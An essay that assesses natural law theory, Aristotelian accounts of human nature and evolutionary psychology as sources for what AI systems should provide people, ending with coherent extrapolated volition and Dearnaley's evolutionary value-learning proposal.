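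The order has three levels. Like everything else, humans tend to preserve themselves, so natural law includes protecting human life. Like other animals, they have sex and bring up young. As rational beings, they are inclined to seek the truth about God and to live in society, so they ought to avoid ignorance and offending the people they live with.

This is close to a list of what AI should provide, but it depends on the fifth step, and people seem to have natural inclinations toward many bad things. Aquinas considered the objection that natural law would then include everything people's appetites incline them toward. He replied that inclinations belong to natural law insofar as reason regulates them. His account can therefore handle the man with a ruinous taste for sugar. The taste directs the man toward food, which keeps him alive, and reason should restrain it when it starts to damage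 his health. But then reason largely decides which inclinations to follow, and Mill would ask what standard it uses.

Edward Feser, a contemporary defender of traditional natural law theory, says in *In Defense of the Perverted Faculty Argument* (2015) that an "inclination" in Aquinas's sense is the direction of a capacity toward its end. It need not be a desire or have a genetic basis. Someone with anorexia may strongly want not to eat, but her digestive system still exists to nourish her, and that end sets the standard for what is good for her. This view relies on Aristotle's metaphysics, in which things have real essences and natural processes are directed toward outcomes. Feser's example is a triangle scrawled on the seat of a moving bus. Its gaps and crooked sides make it a worse triangle than one drawn carefully with a ruler, and nobody would call this a matter of taste.

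But the triangle, like the knife, gains nothing from meeting its standard. The oak is a better example, since deep roots help it to live. Feser also needs to explain why people ought to pursue their natural ends. He argues that anyone who wants what is good for them ought to pursue those ends, and that everyone wants what is good for them. He admits that the second claim is obvious only in a thin sense of "good". A mugger who knows that robbery is evil still thinks it would be good to have money for drugs. But the first claim needs "good" to mean fulfilling human nature, and it doesn't follow that the mugger wants that.

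Feser would answer that a rational mugger who knew all the facts would see that fulfilling his nature is what is good for him. That is true if Aristotle's metaphysics is true, and Feser accepts that a complete defence of his ethics must also defend that metaphysics. If a designer doubts that human capacities have built-in ends, this argument gives them no reason to provide anything.

Aquinas expected less precision from natural law than some of his followers did. In the fourth article he says its general principles are the same for everyone, but the conclusions people draw from them have exceptions. The more specific the conclusion, the more exceptions it has. People should usually return what others have entrusted to them, for example, but not to someone who is trying to harm their country. He also allows that the same act can be virtuous for one person and vicious for another because their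 circumstances differ. A target drawn from Aquinas would therefore identify what matters and leave most decisions to judgement. This would help it fit different people, but two competent judges could easily disagree about whether a system had met it.

His treatment of disagreement is more worrying. He thinks that passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition can prevent people from recognising natural law, and cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry. This is a reasonable explanation of some moral mistakes, but an AI system that reasoned this way could dismiss any user who rejected its idea of the good as someone whose reason had gone wrong.

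### Using a faculty against its purpose

Some of Aquinas's successors wanted firmer rules and derived them from the purposes of particular faculties. Catholic textbooks commonly used this "perverted faculty argument" before the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, above all against contraception. Faith's *Sexual Morality* quotes Henry Davis, who in 1929 called contraception "a grave abuse of a faculty". Feser's more careful version, as it applies to contraception, goes like this:

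1. If a rational agent has a faculty by nature, and the faculty exists for some end, then it cannot be good for the agent to use the faculty in a way contrary to that end.
2. Human sexual faculties exist for procreation and for uniting the couple.
3. Contraception involves using these faculties in a way contrary to procreation.
4. So using contraception cannot be good for people.
5. It is rational to do something only if it is in some way good for us, and never if it frustrates what is good.
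6. So it is never rational to use contraception.

Feser draws the same conclusion about masturbation and homosexual acts. To explain why he needs such a strong first premise, he imagines a devout Mormon couple with nine children who have occasionally used contraception, either to space the births or because another pregnancy might endanger the wife's health or life. They seem to be fulfilling both purposes of sex, and they would have done nothing wrong if the rule were only that people should respect those purposes over a lifetime. But the first premise applies to each act, so it rules out contraception even for them.

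Critics have tried to show that the premise would also forbid harmless things. Many of the best-known examples come from Germain Grisez, a Catholic philosopher who agreed that contraception was wrong but thought this a terrible argument for it. Feser has a reply to each kind of case:

| Proposed counterexample | Feser's reply |
|---|---|
| Chewing gum, or walking on one's hands | This uses an organ for something other than its end, which differs from using it contrary to its end. |
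| Wearing earplugs | Earplugs protect hearing and help people sleep, so they serve natural ends. |
| Sex during pregnancy or after menopause | The couple foresee that they will not conceive but do nothing to prevent it. |
| Removing a diseased womb | Organs exist for the sake of the whole person, so a surgeon may remove one to save her. |
| Shaving, or pumping out excess breast milk | These processes are continuous and have no single outcome that one act could frustrate. |
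| Cleaning one's ears too thoroughly | This may be slightly bad for us, but not every frustration of a natural end is a serious wrong. |

These replies deal with the cruder objections, such as the charge that the argument is an attack on artificial things. Feser approves of spectacles and condemns the withdrawal method, which requires no equipment. Antiperspirant is a harder case. An essay in Public Discourse (2019) points out that underarm sweat seems to carry chemical signals to potential mates, as well as cooling the body. A person who wears antiperspirant in a sauna deliberately makes the sweat glands work while blocking one of their purposes, and nobody thinks this is wrong. Feser had replied to an earlier version of the example that antiperspirant covers too small an area to stop the body from cooling, but that doesn't address the signals, which come from the area it covers.

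Feser could still say that antiperspirant is very slightly bad for people. He holds that a real counterexample would have to frustrate a natural end without being even slightly bad for us, and he thinks his metaphysics makes this impossible. But then no example could count against the first premise, so people who don't accept his metaphysics will want independent evidence that antiperspirant does harm. The Public Discourse essay better explains why sweat glands and sexual organs seem different. People already value human life and marriage, so they notice the biological purposes connected with those values and ignore the rest.

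An AI health assistant that followed this argument could recommend removing a woman's cancerous womb, but it would have to tell a woman whose next pregnancy might kill her that contraception could not be good for her. It would be putting the purpose of her reproductive organs above her own interests.

### Goods that need no derivation

Grisez, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the legal philosopher John Finnis developed an alternative that does not derive values from facts about nature, though they still called it natural law. In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (1987), they accept Hume's gap. Grisez had already attributed this view to Aquinas. On his reading, question 94 contains many self-evident principles, and Aquinas did not deduce the more specific ones from the first. McInerny examines this reading and its strict separation of facts from values in *The Principles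 of Natural Law*, and Feser rejects the reading.

Their method is to ask people why they do things, and to go on asking. *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment* gives the example of brushing one's teeth. People brush their teeth to remove plaque, and they want to remove plaque in order to stay healthy. Somebody might want health for a further purpose, such as finishing a book, but they don't need one for their behaviour to make sense. Health is therefore a basic good, something worth pursuing for its own sake. Grisez and colleagues sort such goods into seven categories, which are roughly:

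- life, including health, safety and having children
- knowledge and the appreciation of beauty
- skilful work and play
- friendship and peace with other people
- inner peace
- agreement between a person's conscience and actions
- religion, or harmony with God or some other ultimate source of meaning

Calling these goods self-evident means that a person who understands what knowledge or friendship is can see that it is worth having, without deducing this from anything else. Finnis supported the claim for knowledge by arguing that its opponents refute themselves, because a person who seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having presumably thinks that this is worth knowing. The argument doesn't extend to the other goods. The lists of goods also vary. Finnis's 1980 list included practical reasonableness, and Grisez later added marriage. An atheist may well deny that religion is a good,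 and a designer can't settle the dispute by calling it self-evident.

The new theory also holds that we have to recognise the goods before we can understand human nature, although Grisez and colleagues agree that the goods fulfil people because of what humans are like. The Public Discourse essay gives the example of the human intellect, which makes both knowledge and deception possible. We cannot learn which of these the intellect is for by looking at what it can do. We conclude that it is for knowledge because we already see that truth is worth having. Feser thinks we should instead find out what is good for people by studying their nature from outside, as we would with a tree. If Grisez and colleagues are right, a team specifying what AI should provide cannot get the answer from biologists. It has to judge what is good first, and biologists can then explain how to achieve it.

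Pleasure is missing from that list. Grisez and colleagues distinguish the emotional appeal of an action from the benefit that gives someone a reason to do it. They say that when people deliberately choose to eat, eating serves goods such as life and fellowship. On this account, the man with the sweets feels a strong desire to eat them, but has little reason to if he eats alone and ruins his health. This slightly undervalues enjoyment. Most people would say that the taste of a chocolate is some reason to eat it, even if a weak one, and an assistant that gave enjoyment no weight would be unpleasant to deal with.

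The distinction is more helpful with the lonely user who wants a chatbot for a friend. His relief is real, but on this view friendship is a relationship between persons who care about each other's good. Grisez and colleagues also hold that human intelligence is not reducible to anything material, which seems to exclude friendship with software. A chatbot might then remove his feeling of loneliness without giving him the good of friendship. Finnis made a similar point with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. He thought a person who spent a lifetime in the machine would miss nearly everything worth having, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. This target avoids the main fault of preferences, because a system cannot meet it merely by making its users feel satisfied.

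### A target without a total

Designers usually express an AI system's objective as a quantity to maximise. With several goods, the obvious way to do this is to score each option as

U = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where each g measures how much the option contributes to one good and each w is the weight of that good. Grisez and colleagues deny that there are correct weights. The basic goods are incommensurable, which according to NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* means that no basic good is better than another. The legal philosopher Robert George explains this by saying that each of them is an ultimate reason for acting. If there were some further thing that both friendship and knowledge produced, people could compare them by how much of it they produced, but then neither would be ultimate.

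The claim applies even within a single good. Robert Koons, a philosopher who discusses the thesis critically, quotes an example about choosing between a holiday at the beach and one in the mountains, each of which has some appeal that the other lacks. A well-known argument in the philosophy of value, the small-improvement argument, shows why a single score may be unable to represent such a choice. Suppose that neither holiday is better than the other. If both have a score, the scores must be equal:

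U(beach) = U(mountains).

Now the beach hotel adds a free breakfast, which makes the beach holiday slightly better. Its score rises, so it must now be better than the mountains. Yet someone who was torn between the two holidays will often still be torn after hearing about the breakfast. If this reflects the value of the holidays, they were never equal, and no assignment of numbers is right. A supporter of a single score can reply that one holiday was better all along and the person couldn't tell which. The argument doesn't rule this out, but the supporter then has to explain what makes that holiday better.

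A system can reject some options even without a total. If one treatment is worse than another for a patient's health and no better in any other way, there is no reason to choose it. The system can also reject options that break moral rules. NLNRAC's *The New Natural Law Theory* reports that Grisez, in a late formula, said people should always contribute to the flourishing of the whole community and never intentionally impede it. The school applies this to particular choices through more specific principles it calls modes of responsibility, and Grisez and colleagues think some of the resulting prohibitions are absolute. A system built on the theory would discard the forbidden options first, then those that are worse in some way and better in none, and let its user choose from the rest.

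On this view, friendship is a good for the contented woman who lives alone, as it is for everyone, but she has no duty to have as much of it as possible and may reasonably devote her life to painting instead. The assistant might mention a party but would have no grounds for nagging her about it. The theory also absolutely forbids intentionally killing the innocent, so a system that followed it could not kill someone however large the gain elsewhere. Because this rule depends on intention, designers would have to decide what it means for an AI system to intend a harm rather than cause it as a side effect.

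The theory is less helpful to a system that allocates resources for many people. Suppose a government's planning system can spend a million pounds either on clinics that will save two lives or on teaching 300 adults to read. It cannot leave the choice to one user, and regularly choosing the clinics would imply something about how much literacy it would give up for a life. George answers a related objection, that people often make such choices on good grounds, by pointing out that only basic goods are incommensurable. Two routes to the same clinic can easily be compared by cost. Natural lawyers can add that fairness and a community's earlier commitments can guide a choice without assigning weights to the goods. These considerations help, but in a case like this they will often permit several quite different budgets.

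*Value Incommensurability in Natural Law Ethics* (Shea, 2023) notes that natural-law theorists also disagree about the thesis among themselves. Feser defends the older view that the goods form a hierarchy. In his view, the lower goods come first in practice, since nobody can pursue truth without staying alive, but they exist for the sake of the higher ones. A designer who followed him could rank the goods, and would regard feeding people as ultimately a way of letting them think, though few hungry people would see it that way. Moore suggested something similar about metaphysics.

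### Life forms and natural defects

Another group of philosophers kept Aristotle's idea that a living thing has a standard of its own, but relied less on his metaphysics and usually not at all on theology. They started from the way people describe animals. It is hard to say what makes an ordinary sentence like "Wolves hunt in packs" true. It means more than that at least one wolf does, but it doesn't mean that every wolf does, because some live alone. Michael Thompson argued in 1995 that it doesn't mean "most wolves" either. "Mayflies breed shortly before they die" correctly describes how mayflies live, although most die long before they can breed.

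Thompson held that sentences of this kind describe a life form, the way of living that belongs to a species. An individual can therefore fall short of the description without making it false. A three-legged cat does not refute "Cats are four-legged". As Feser says in his summary of this work, the cat is a defective instance of its kind.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot used descriptions of how a species lives to explain what makes something a defect. Not every departure from such a description is a defect. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but if the patch plays no part in how they live, a bird without it is not defective. A feature matters if it contributes to what members of the species have to do, such as feeding, growing up and reproducing. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright and get water, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Lionesses have to teach their cubs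 to survive, so one that neglects them is defective too. Foot also counted a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt as defective, just as it would be if it could not see or run properly.

Humans depend on cooperation even more than wolves do. They get much of what they need by making agreements, teaching one another and relying on people they cannot supervise. Foot concluded that humans need to be trustworthy in the way that wolves need to hunt together, so a person who breaks promises whenever it is convenient has a natural defect. She thought that this defect, like moral faults in general, was a defect of the will, the part of a person that recognises reasons and acts on them. Rosalind Hursthouse gave the theory more structure in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She argued that we evaluate social animals by how well their parts, behaviour and emotions serve four ends: the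 individual's survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. On her account, a human character trait is a virtue if it serves these ends well.

This standard gives the word "natural" a definite meaning and doesn't depend on what any user wants. Unlike a knife, a living thing usually benefits from meeting the standard for its kind, but there are exceptions. Geach wrote that people need virtues as bees need stings, knowing that a bee may die from using its sting. A brave person may likewise die from being brave. A system that tried to make people good examples of humanity might sometimes harm them, so its designers would still have to say whether they wanted good humans or humans whose lives go well.

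### Hostility to outsiders

Human beings have fought wars throughout recorded history, and people in many societies favour their own group and distrust strangers. "Humans are hostile to outsiders" seems to be the same kind of sentence as "Wolves hunt in packs". If it describes the human life form, then a person who welcomes strangers has a defect, and an AI system that provides for natural behaviours should help people be hostile to outsiders.

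Foot's defenders answer that a life form is not a statistical average. Something can belong to a life form even if most individuals never do it, as with the mayflies. Conversely, nearly every member of a species could have a disease without the disease becoming part of how the species lives. So even if surveys found hostility everywhere, they would not establish that hostility belongs to the human life form.

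This is a good reply to anyone who relies on frequency alone, but a critic can use Foot's own test and ask whether hostility benefits the species. It might, because groups that drove their neighbours away would have kept more food and land, and the good functioning of the group is one of Hursthouse's four ends. Male chimpanzees patrol the edges of their territory together and sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities. A male who always hung back would seem defective for the same reason as Foot's freeloading wolf. Most people will accept this about chimpanzees, but if the method is the same for humans, it may yield the same result.

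Hursthouse replies that the method works differently for humans. Other animals cannot help living in the way characteristic of their species, whereas humans characteristically act on reasons, which means living in some way they can rightly see as good. Foot similarly held that a person who chooses not to have children need not be defective, because the human good involves more than survival and reproduction. On this view, hostility to strangers is not part of the standard if people have no good reason for it, however useful it was to their ancestors. This is the right result about strangers, but it now depends on what people have good reason to do, and facts about the species are only some of the considerations relevant to that.

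Thompson argued instead that people know the human life form by living it, which is not how they know the life form of wolves. If so, no record of wars could overrule that knowledge. But people, who all live human lives, have reached opposite conclusions about strangers, so this knowledge would be of little use to a designer trying to get two people to agree.

### Human nature as an ethical judgement

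Martha Nussbaum thinks it was always a mistake to look for a neutral description of human nature. Her *Aristotle on Human Nature and the Foundations of Ethics* (1995) replies to Bernard Williams, who thought that Aristotle had tried to support ethics with facts about human nature from outside ethics, and that modern science no longer supplies that support. Nussbaum answers that Aristotle never attempted this. In her view, calling something part of human nature already means making an ethical judgement, because it means judging it so important that a life without it would not be a human life at all.

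One of Nussbaum's examples comes from Plato's *Philebus*. Protarchus believes that pleasure is the only good, and Socrates asks him to imagine a life full of pleasure but without thought, memory or belief. He would not know that he was enjoying himself, and would be living the life of a shellfish. Protarchus doesn't want this. He discovers that he cares about being a creature that thinks, and that he would not regard the shellfish's pleasant life as a life for him. He learns this without being told any new biological facts about humans. Nussbaum treats Aristotle's claim that humans are social animals in the same way. Aristotle says that nobody would choose to have every good thing if it meant being alone, and he expects his readers to recognise themselves in this.

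If she is right, nobody can use human nature to prove an ethical conclusion to someone who does not already share some of the values in it. A designer who said "AI should provide company because humans are social by nature" would be repeating a judgement that company is important. This would avoid Hume's and Moore's objections, but the appeal to nature would not give the designer's claim the authority it seemed to.

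The concept still has some use. It directs attention to what people have in common, such as having bodies, facing death and depending on others in childhood, whereas a discussion of preferences would start from their differences. It also raises the question of whether someone could accept a proposed change and still recognise the result as their own kind of life. The question is worth asking about an AI system that could keep its users constantly pleased, since a user who ended up like the shellfish would report no dissatisfaction. Nussbaum later turned judgements of this kind into a list of capabilities that governments should secure for everyone. But the concept is dangerous when people apply it to one another, because "this is not a human life" can sound like a verdict on somebody who is living it. It also doesn't help when people still disagree after reflection. Protarchus gave up his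 position, for example, but another person might have preferred to be the shellfish.

### The Pope on artificial intelligence

The Catholic Church, which has done more than any other institution to preserve the natural law tradition, also starts from an openly evaluative idea of the human being when it discusses AI. Pope Leo XIV made AI the main subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). An encyclical is a formal letter on the Church's teaching, and this one was signed on 15 May and released on 25 May (Catholic World Report, *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026).

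Leo XIV starts with the claim that humanity's true identity becomes clear only in Christ, rather than with a list of inclinations. A later chapter bases the Church's social teaching on the human person as an image of God and on the equal dignity of everyone. He proposes judging technology by whether it protects that dignity, serves the common good and promotes the "integral development" of every human being, which the Church uses to mean development in all parts of life, including the spiritual. He regards technology as a human activity as old as history, not as something opposed to nature. He thinks it has greatly improved living conditions, though people can do harm with it when they do not direct it toward the good. A defender of "natural behaviours" who wanted people to live with less technology would find little support in this.

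Leo XIV is more concerned with who decides. He observes that private companies, many of them transnational and richer than governments, now drive technological development. He explains the danger with two stories from the Bible. The builders of Babel had one language, one technology and one direction, and he thinks their project failed partly because it replaced diversity with uniformity. Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by listening to families' concerns and giving each family a section to repair, rather than imposing a solution from above. The encyclical's principles also include subsidiarity, the Catholic teaching that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones, such as families and local communities, can do for themselves.

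These stories pose a problem for anyone who hopes to build one account of human nature into a system that a billion people use. Even if the account were correct, a few engineers imposing it on everyone would resemble the builders of Babel more than Nehemiah. Leo XIV does think there is a truth about what humans are, and he invites people of every belief to work with the Church for the common good. Those who do not share his faith can accept much of what he says about dignity and power, but not the reason he gives for it. Aquinas expected something like this partial agreement, because he thought that everyone could know the first principles of natural law and that much of what the Gospel teaches goes beyond nature.

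## Evolutionary psychology as a guide to what people want

Feser's argument depends on human capacities having built-in ends, which many people don't accept. Biologists mean something more modest when they say that the heart is for pumping blood: hearts spread because they pumped blood for the ancestors of the animals that now have them. Evolutionary psychologists apply the same reasoning to the mind. If they succeed, designers could find out what people want by learning what human minds evolved to do, without relying on Aristotle's metaphysics or on what people happen to choose or say.

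Evolutionary psychology can guide what AI should provide only if psychologists can identify evolved wants and it is sensible for AI to serve them. Psychologists have had mixed success so far, but the bigger problem is whether AI should serve such wants at all.

### How the field reasons

Some evolved traits are by-products rather than adaptations. They come along with an adaptation but did not themselves help our ancestors reproduce. For example, the minerals that make bones strong also make them white, but the whiteness did nothing for our ancestors. An adaptation's ancestral environment is the conditions in which natural selection shaped it. For many human traits, psychologists have in mind the life of African hunter-gatherers, though some traits, such as eyes, evolved much earlier.

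Tooby and Cosmides (2015) think that, besides general-purpose learning and reasoning, the mind has specialised circuits that respond differently to different things because those things mattered to our ancestors' reproduction. They contrast this view with what they call the Standard Social Science Model, in which the mind consists mostly of learning and reasoning that work the same way on any subject.

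Researchers look for such circuits by identifying a problem that ancestors faced, predicting a mental mechanism that would have solved it, and testing whether living people have that mechanism. ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?* adds that the mechanism should develop reliably in almost everyone, or almost everyone of one sex, wherever conditions are not too different from ancestral ones. Reading fails this test, because many populations have lived without writing and people who are never taught to read don't pick it up. But reading is complex and useful, so a psychologist in a world where everyone could read, and where people had forgotten that anyone ever couldn't, might take it for an adaptation.

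### Mate preferences in 37 cultures

The field's best-known predictions are about what men and women look for in a partner. *Chinese and UK participants' preferences for physical attractiveness and social status* traces these predictions to problems that ancestral men and women faced. Women's fertility falls faster with age than men's, so men who preferred signs of youth and health should have left more descendants. Pregnancy and breastfeeding increase women's need for resources and make resources harder to get, so women should care more than men about whether a long-term partner can provide them.

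David Buss tested five such predictions in *Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989), covering earning capacity, ambition, youth, looks and chastity. His 37 samples from 33 countries included 10,047 people. FORRT's *Gender Differences in Human Mate Preferences* describes how he and his collaborators gathered the questionnaires by hand. Women cared more than men about signs that a partner could get resources, and men cared more than women about signs of reproductive capacity. Since people may misreport what they want, Buss also compared the answers with actual ages at marriage in 27 of the countries.

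The main differences have held up. *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* repeated the classic tests with 14,399 new participants. Men again had a stronger preference for young, attractive partners, and women for older partners with good financial prospects. The differences look larger when researchers consider many traits together. According to PsyPost's *Cross-cultural study finds wide gap in what men and women want*, Daniel Conroy-Beam and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the 37 cultures and could predict a person's sex with 92% accuracy from how they rated 18 traits in a preferred partner.

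The reasons for the differences are less clear. In the main rival account, they come from social roles, and women want partners who can earn because societies have made it hard for women to earn. If so, the differences should shrink as men and women become more equal. The 45-country study found that couples were closer in age in more equal countries, but equality did not reliably predict the other preferences. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sex Differences in Preferences for Physical Attractiveness and Good Earning Capacity*, also found little evidence that the differences shrink with equality, among 3,073 people in 36 countries.

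These results count against a simple social-role account, but two other studies make the evolutionary account of resource preferences look incomplete. *Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality* found that people ranked a partner's resources lower when they were richer themselves, but their preference for good looks did not rise. *Deconfounding Sex and Sex of Partner in Mate-Preference Research* included bisexual participants, so it could separate the effect of a person's own sex from that of their partner's sex. Preferences about age and looks depended on the participant's own sex, as the evolutionary account predicts, but preferences about resources did not. Men and women both wanted more of every trait from male partners, which may explain part of the difference Buss found.

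A designer would also need to know whether people's answers match their behaviour. *A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,358 people in 43 countries. Both sexes, and women especially, cared more about looks than they said. Women overestimated how much a partner's earning potential mattered to them, and men underestimated it. A dating assistant that relied on the questionnaires would therefore introduce women to too many high-earning men, even though women do rate earning potential as more important than men do.

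### Preferences across the menstrual cycle

The ovulatory shift hypothesis, a more specific prediction, has held up much worse. It predicts that hormonal changes make women more sexually attracted to masculine or symmetrical men on the days when they can conceive. *The role of hormones in attraction and visual attention to facial masculinity* explains the reasoning. If symmetry is a sign of health and a strong immune system, women who preferred it while fertile would have had healthier children. On other days, the same preference would have risked losing a partner for no benefit.

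Several studies found that women preferred more masculine faces during the fertile phase of their cycle. But *Preferences across the Menstrual Cycle for Masculinity and Symmetry* noted that the strong evidence came from artificial images, and found no shift when women looked at photographs of real faces and bodies. Jones, Hahn and colleagues (2018) then followed 584 women and measured hormones in their saliva. Their paper, *No Compelling Evidence that Preferences for Facial Masculinity Track Changes in Women's Hormonal Status*, reported no convincing link between changes in the hormones and which faces the women preferred.

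*Time perception of attractive male faces and voices* describes a continuing dispute over whether women's preferences in men shift on fertile days. One meta-analysis found no shift toward supposedly high-quality men and attributed earlier positive findings to imprecise estimates of when those days fall. The claim that women prefer more masculine faces on fertile days now looks false, or the effect is too small to matter, though for years it had a plausible evolutionary explanation and several supporting experiments. A company that trusted them could have built a dating app that changed its recommendations over each user's menstrual cycle to serve a preference that women probably don't have.

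### Stories that are hard to test

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had warned about such reasoning in a 1979 paper on the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over when builders set a dome on rounded arches. The mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake about organisms. In their view, biologists divide an animal into traits, invent a reason why selection favoured each one, and invent another if the first fails. They seldom consider that a trait might be a by-product or an accident. If biologists can always invent another reason, no evidence can show that a trait is not an adaptation.

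Evolutionary psychologists reply that their particular hypotheses can fail, and the cycle studies are an example. Jones and colleagues looked for the change in preferences that the hypothesis predicted and didn't find it. This fairly answers the charge that nobody can test such stories, but not the complaint that they are easy to invent, since a researcher whose story fails can still propose another.

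The philosopher David Buller made a longer case against the field in *Adapting Minds* (2005). He argued that we know too little about ancestral life to say which problems people's minds had to solve, and that human minds have probably kept evolving since the Stone Age. He also questioned the evidence that women prefer high-status men. Many of the women in those studies came from well-off backgrounds, and people tend to marry within their own class, so the women might only have preferred men of their own class.

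The income study mentioned above is some evidence against that last suggestion, because its richer participants cared less about a partner's resources. Buller's argument about recent evolution is stronger. Lactase persistence spread after people began to keep herds, very late in the history of the species. A common reply is that one genetic change can keep an enzyme switched on, whereas a complex mental mechanism would need many changes and so much more time. That makes a wholly new mechanism unlikely, but selection could still have adjusted the strength of an old one.

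Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, went further than Buller and argued that the field is impossible in its current form. Suppose psychologists find a mechanism that makes living people wary of strangers. To explain it as an adaptation, they have to show that ancestors had the same mechanism, that selection favoured it for what it still does, and that the modern mechanism descends from the ancestral one. Smith calls this the matching problem. Without that evidence, the wariness might come from similar experiences, just as schooling makes readers' brains resemble one another.

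Minds leave no fossils, so psychologists usually infer the ancestral mechanism from the problem it would have solved. Smith's own summary, *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), objects that the same problem can be divided in different ways. Avoiding predators could be one problem or many, such as noticing snakes and outrunning big cats. Each division suggests a different set of mechanisms, and nothing in the ancestral environment determines which division is correct. Biologists who study other animals can run breeding experiments or compare closely related species, but breeding experiments on humans would be unethical, and no other living species is close enough to us to be much help.

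*Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?* begins its reply to Smith with the example of blinking. She thinks it highly plausible that blinking evolved to protect the eye, partly because all groups of mammals blink. So comparison with other species can sometimes solve the matching problem, and psychologists have used it to study attachment, maternal care and the avoidance of disease. The problem is harder to solve for traits that only humans have. For language, researchers can look at genes such as FOXP2. Rare mutations in it seem to disrupt speech, and nearby DNA shows signs of accelerated human evolution, but this evidence is only suggestive. The reply also argues that scientists accept the best available explanation without direct proof of every part of it, as Smith does when she accepts the account of blinking without having been shown the genes for it.

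The reply refutes the claim of impossibility, but it also indicates where the field is weakest. Evidence from other mammals is most useful for studying traits that humans share with them, such as infants' attachment to their mothers. It is less useful for studying moral ideas, which designers would most like to learn about.

*The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (2024) applies Smith's objection to mental disorders. Some psychiatrists explain certain disorders as cases of mismatch, in which an adaptation does harm because the environment has changed. But no one can say that a mechanism is mismatched to its current environment without knowing what it did in the environment where it evolved.

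### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most developed proposal for using evolutionary psychology in AI began as an alternative to an older idea, coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced that idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

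For a superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky wanted to extend this to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want after several changes:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster, so they find the answers that more time would have given them.
- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include the murder.
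- They have grown up further together, so the prediction includes what they would learn from one another.

The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agree. A strong and settled wish of 10% of people could block a weak and confused wish of 60%, so a majority would not always prevail. The AI would also need more agreement to do something than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the predictions were too uncertain or contradictory, it should wait or shut down safely instead of guessing.

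Like other versions of informed preference, coherent extrapolated volition can correct factual mistakes and offer some protection against people's worst impulses. But nobody knows how to compute it, and LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as a main problem that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky added a note that his account had gone out of date after two days. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he came to think the essay had confused a procedure for starting an AI with a description of a good world to live in.

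### The evolutionary proposal

Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, posted on 23 December 2025, proposes an alternative to Yudkowsky's procedure. Dearnaley was not sure that the procedure would settle on an answer, or on only one. His paper defines human values as evolved adaptations about outcomes, which would at least give AI systems a subject to research. He expects that they would have to come close to completing the field of evolutionary psychology, and probably much of neurology and psychology too.

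Dearnaley also uses evolution to explain why AI should serve people. Evolution shapes dam-building to benefit beavers, because a dam has no descendants of its own. He thinks an AI is likewise a tool, so its makers should make human well-being its only final goal. He concludes that people should not treat AI systems, at least properly aligned ones, as having interests that matter morally, because aligned systems would not want to be treated that way. One commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters however the being came to exist, and evolutionary theory cannot refute that.

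Dearnaley divides human values into two parts. The first is what people want for themselves and their relatives, which might include all the money in every bank vault in town. The second is a set of evolved compromises that let people live together, including the sense that most of this money is not theirs. He thinks fairness makes everyone in the group count about equally, and that the group is now all humans and, to some extent, their cats and dogs.

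Because these values rank only some outcomes, they form what mathematicians call a partial ordering. Suppose that there are only three outcomes:

F = people survive in a society that puts individual freedom first  
C = people survive in a society that puts group cohesion first  
E = everybody dies

Shared human intuitions rank F above E and C above E, but they do not rank F against C. An AI with a complete scoring rule U fits these intuitions as long as

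U(F) > U(E) and U(C) > U(E).

It may score F above C, C above F, or both the same. Natural law theorists such as Grisez also left some choices unranked, but they did so because they thought the goods themselves had no common measure. Dearnaley does so only because evolution did not give people a shared answer.

The proposal is therefore clearest about disasters. Dearnaley suggests treating survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a softer aim, and avoiding irreversible choices that people might regret. He leaves the rest for different societies to decide. But most of what an AI does every day involves choices the proposal doesn't rank, so two designers could follow the definition fully and build systems with opposite goals.

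Limiting the definition to adaptations causes another difficulty. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that people wince at a stranger's stubbed toe because our ancestors predicted what others would do by using their own brains as a model, and came to feel some of the pain they imagined. If that is right, some human sympathy began as a by-product of predicting friends and enemies. A strict reading of Dearnaley's definition would leave that sympathy out, but it would be absurd for an AI to care less about kindness because it began by accident.

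### Conflicting values and tribal ones

Commenters objected that human values conflict every day, so they are a problem rather than a solution. Dearnaley agreed that they conflict, but said he meant only the values that the great majority of people share. Some of these shared values could depend on circumstances. For example, if people who grow up in dangerous times reliably come to care more about cohesion, that tendency might itself be an adaptation, and the definition would then include it.

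Dearnaley left open what to do if 96–98% of people had the genes for a shared value and the rest did not. His critic thought the split was closer to 50–50 on matters that people have to decide together, and pointed out that people with shared genes still have different blood types. This objection is serious because removing every disputed value would avoid conflict but leave a target that is little help in governing a country. The target would include parks and flowers but omit the balance between freedom and cohesion.

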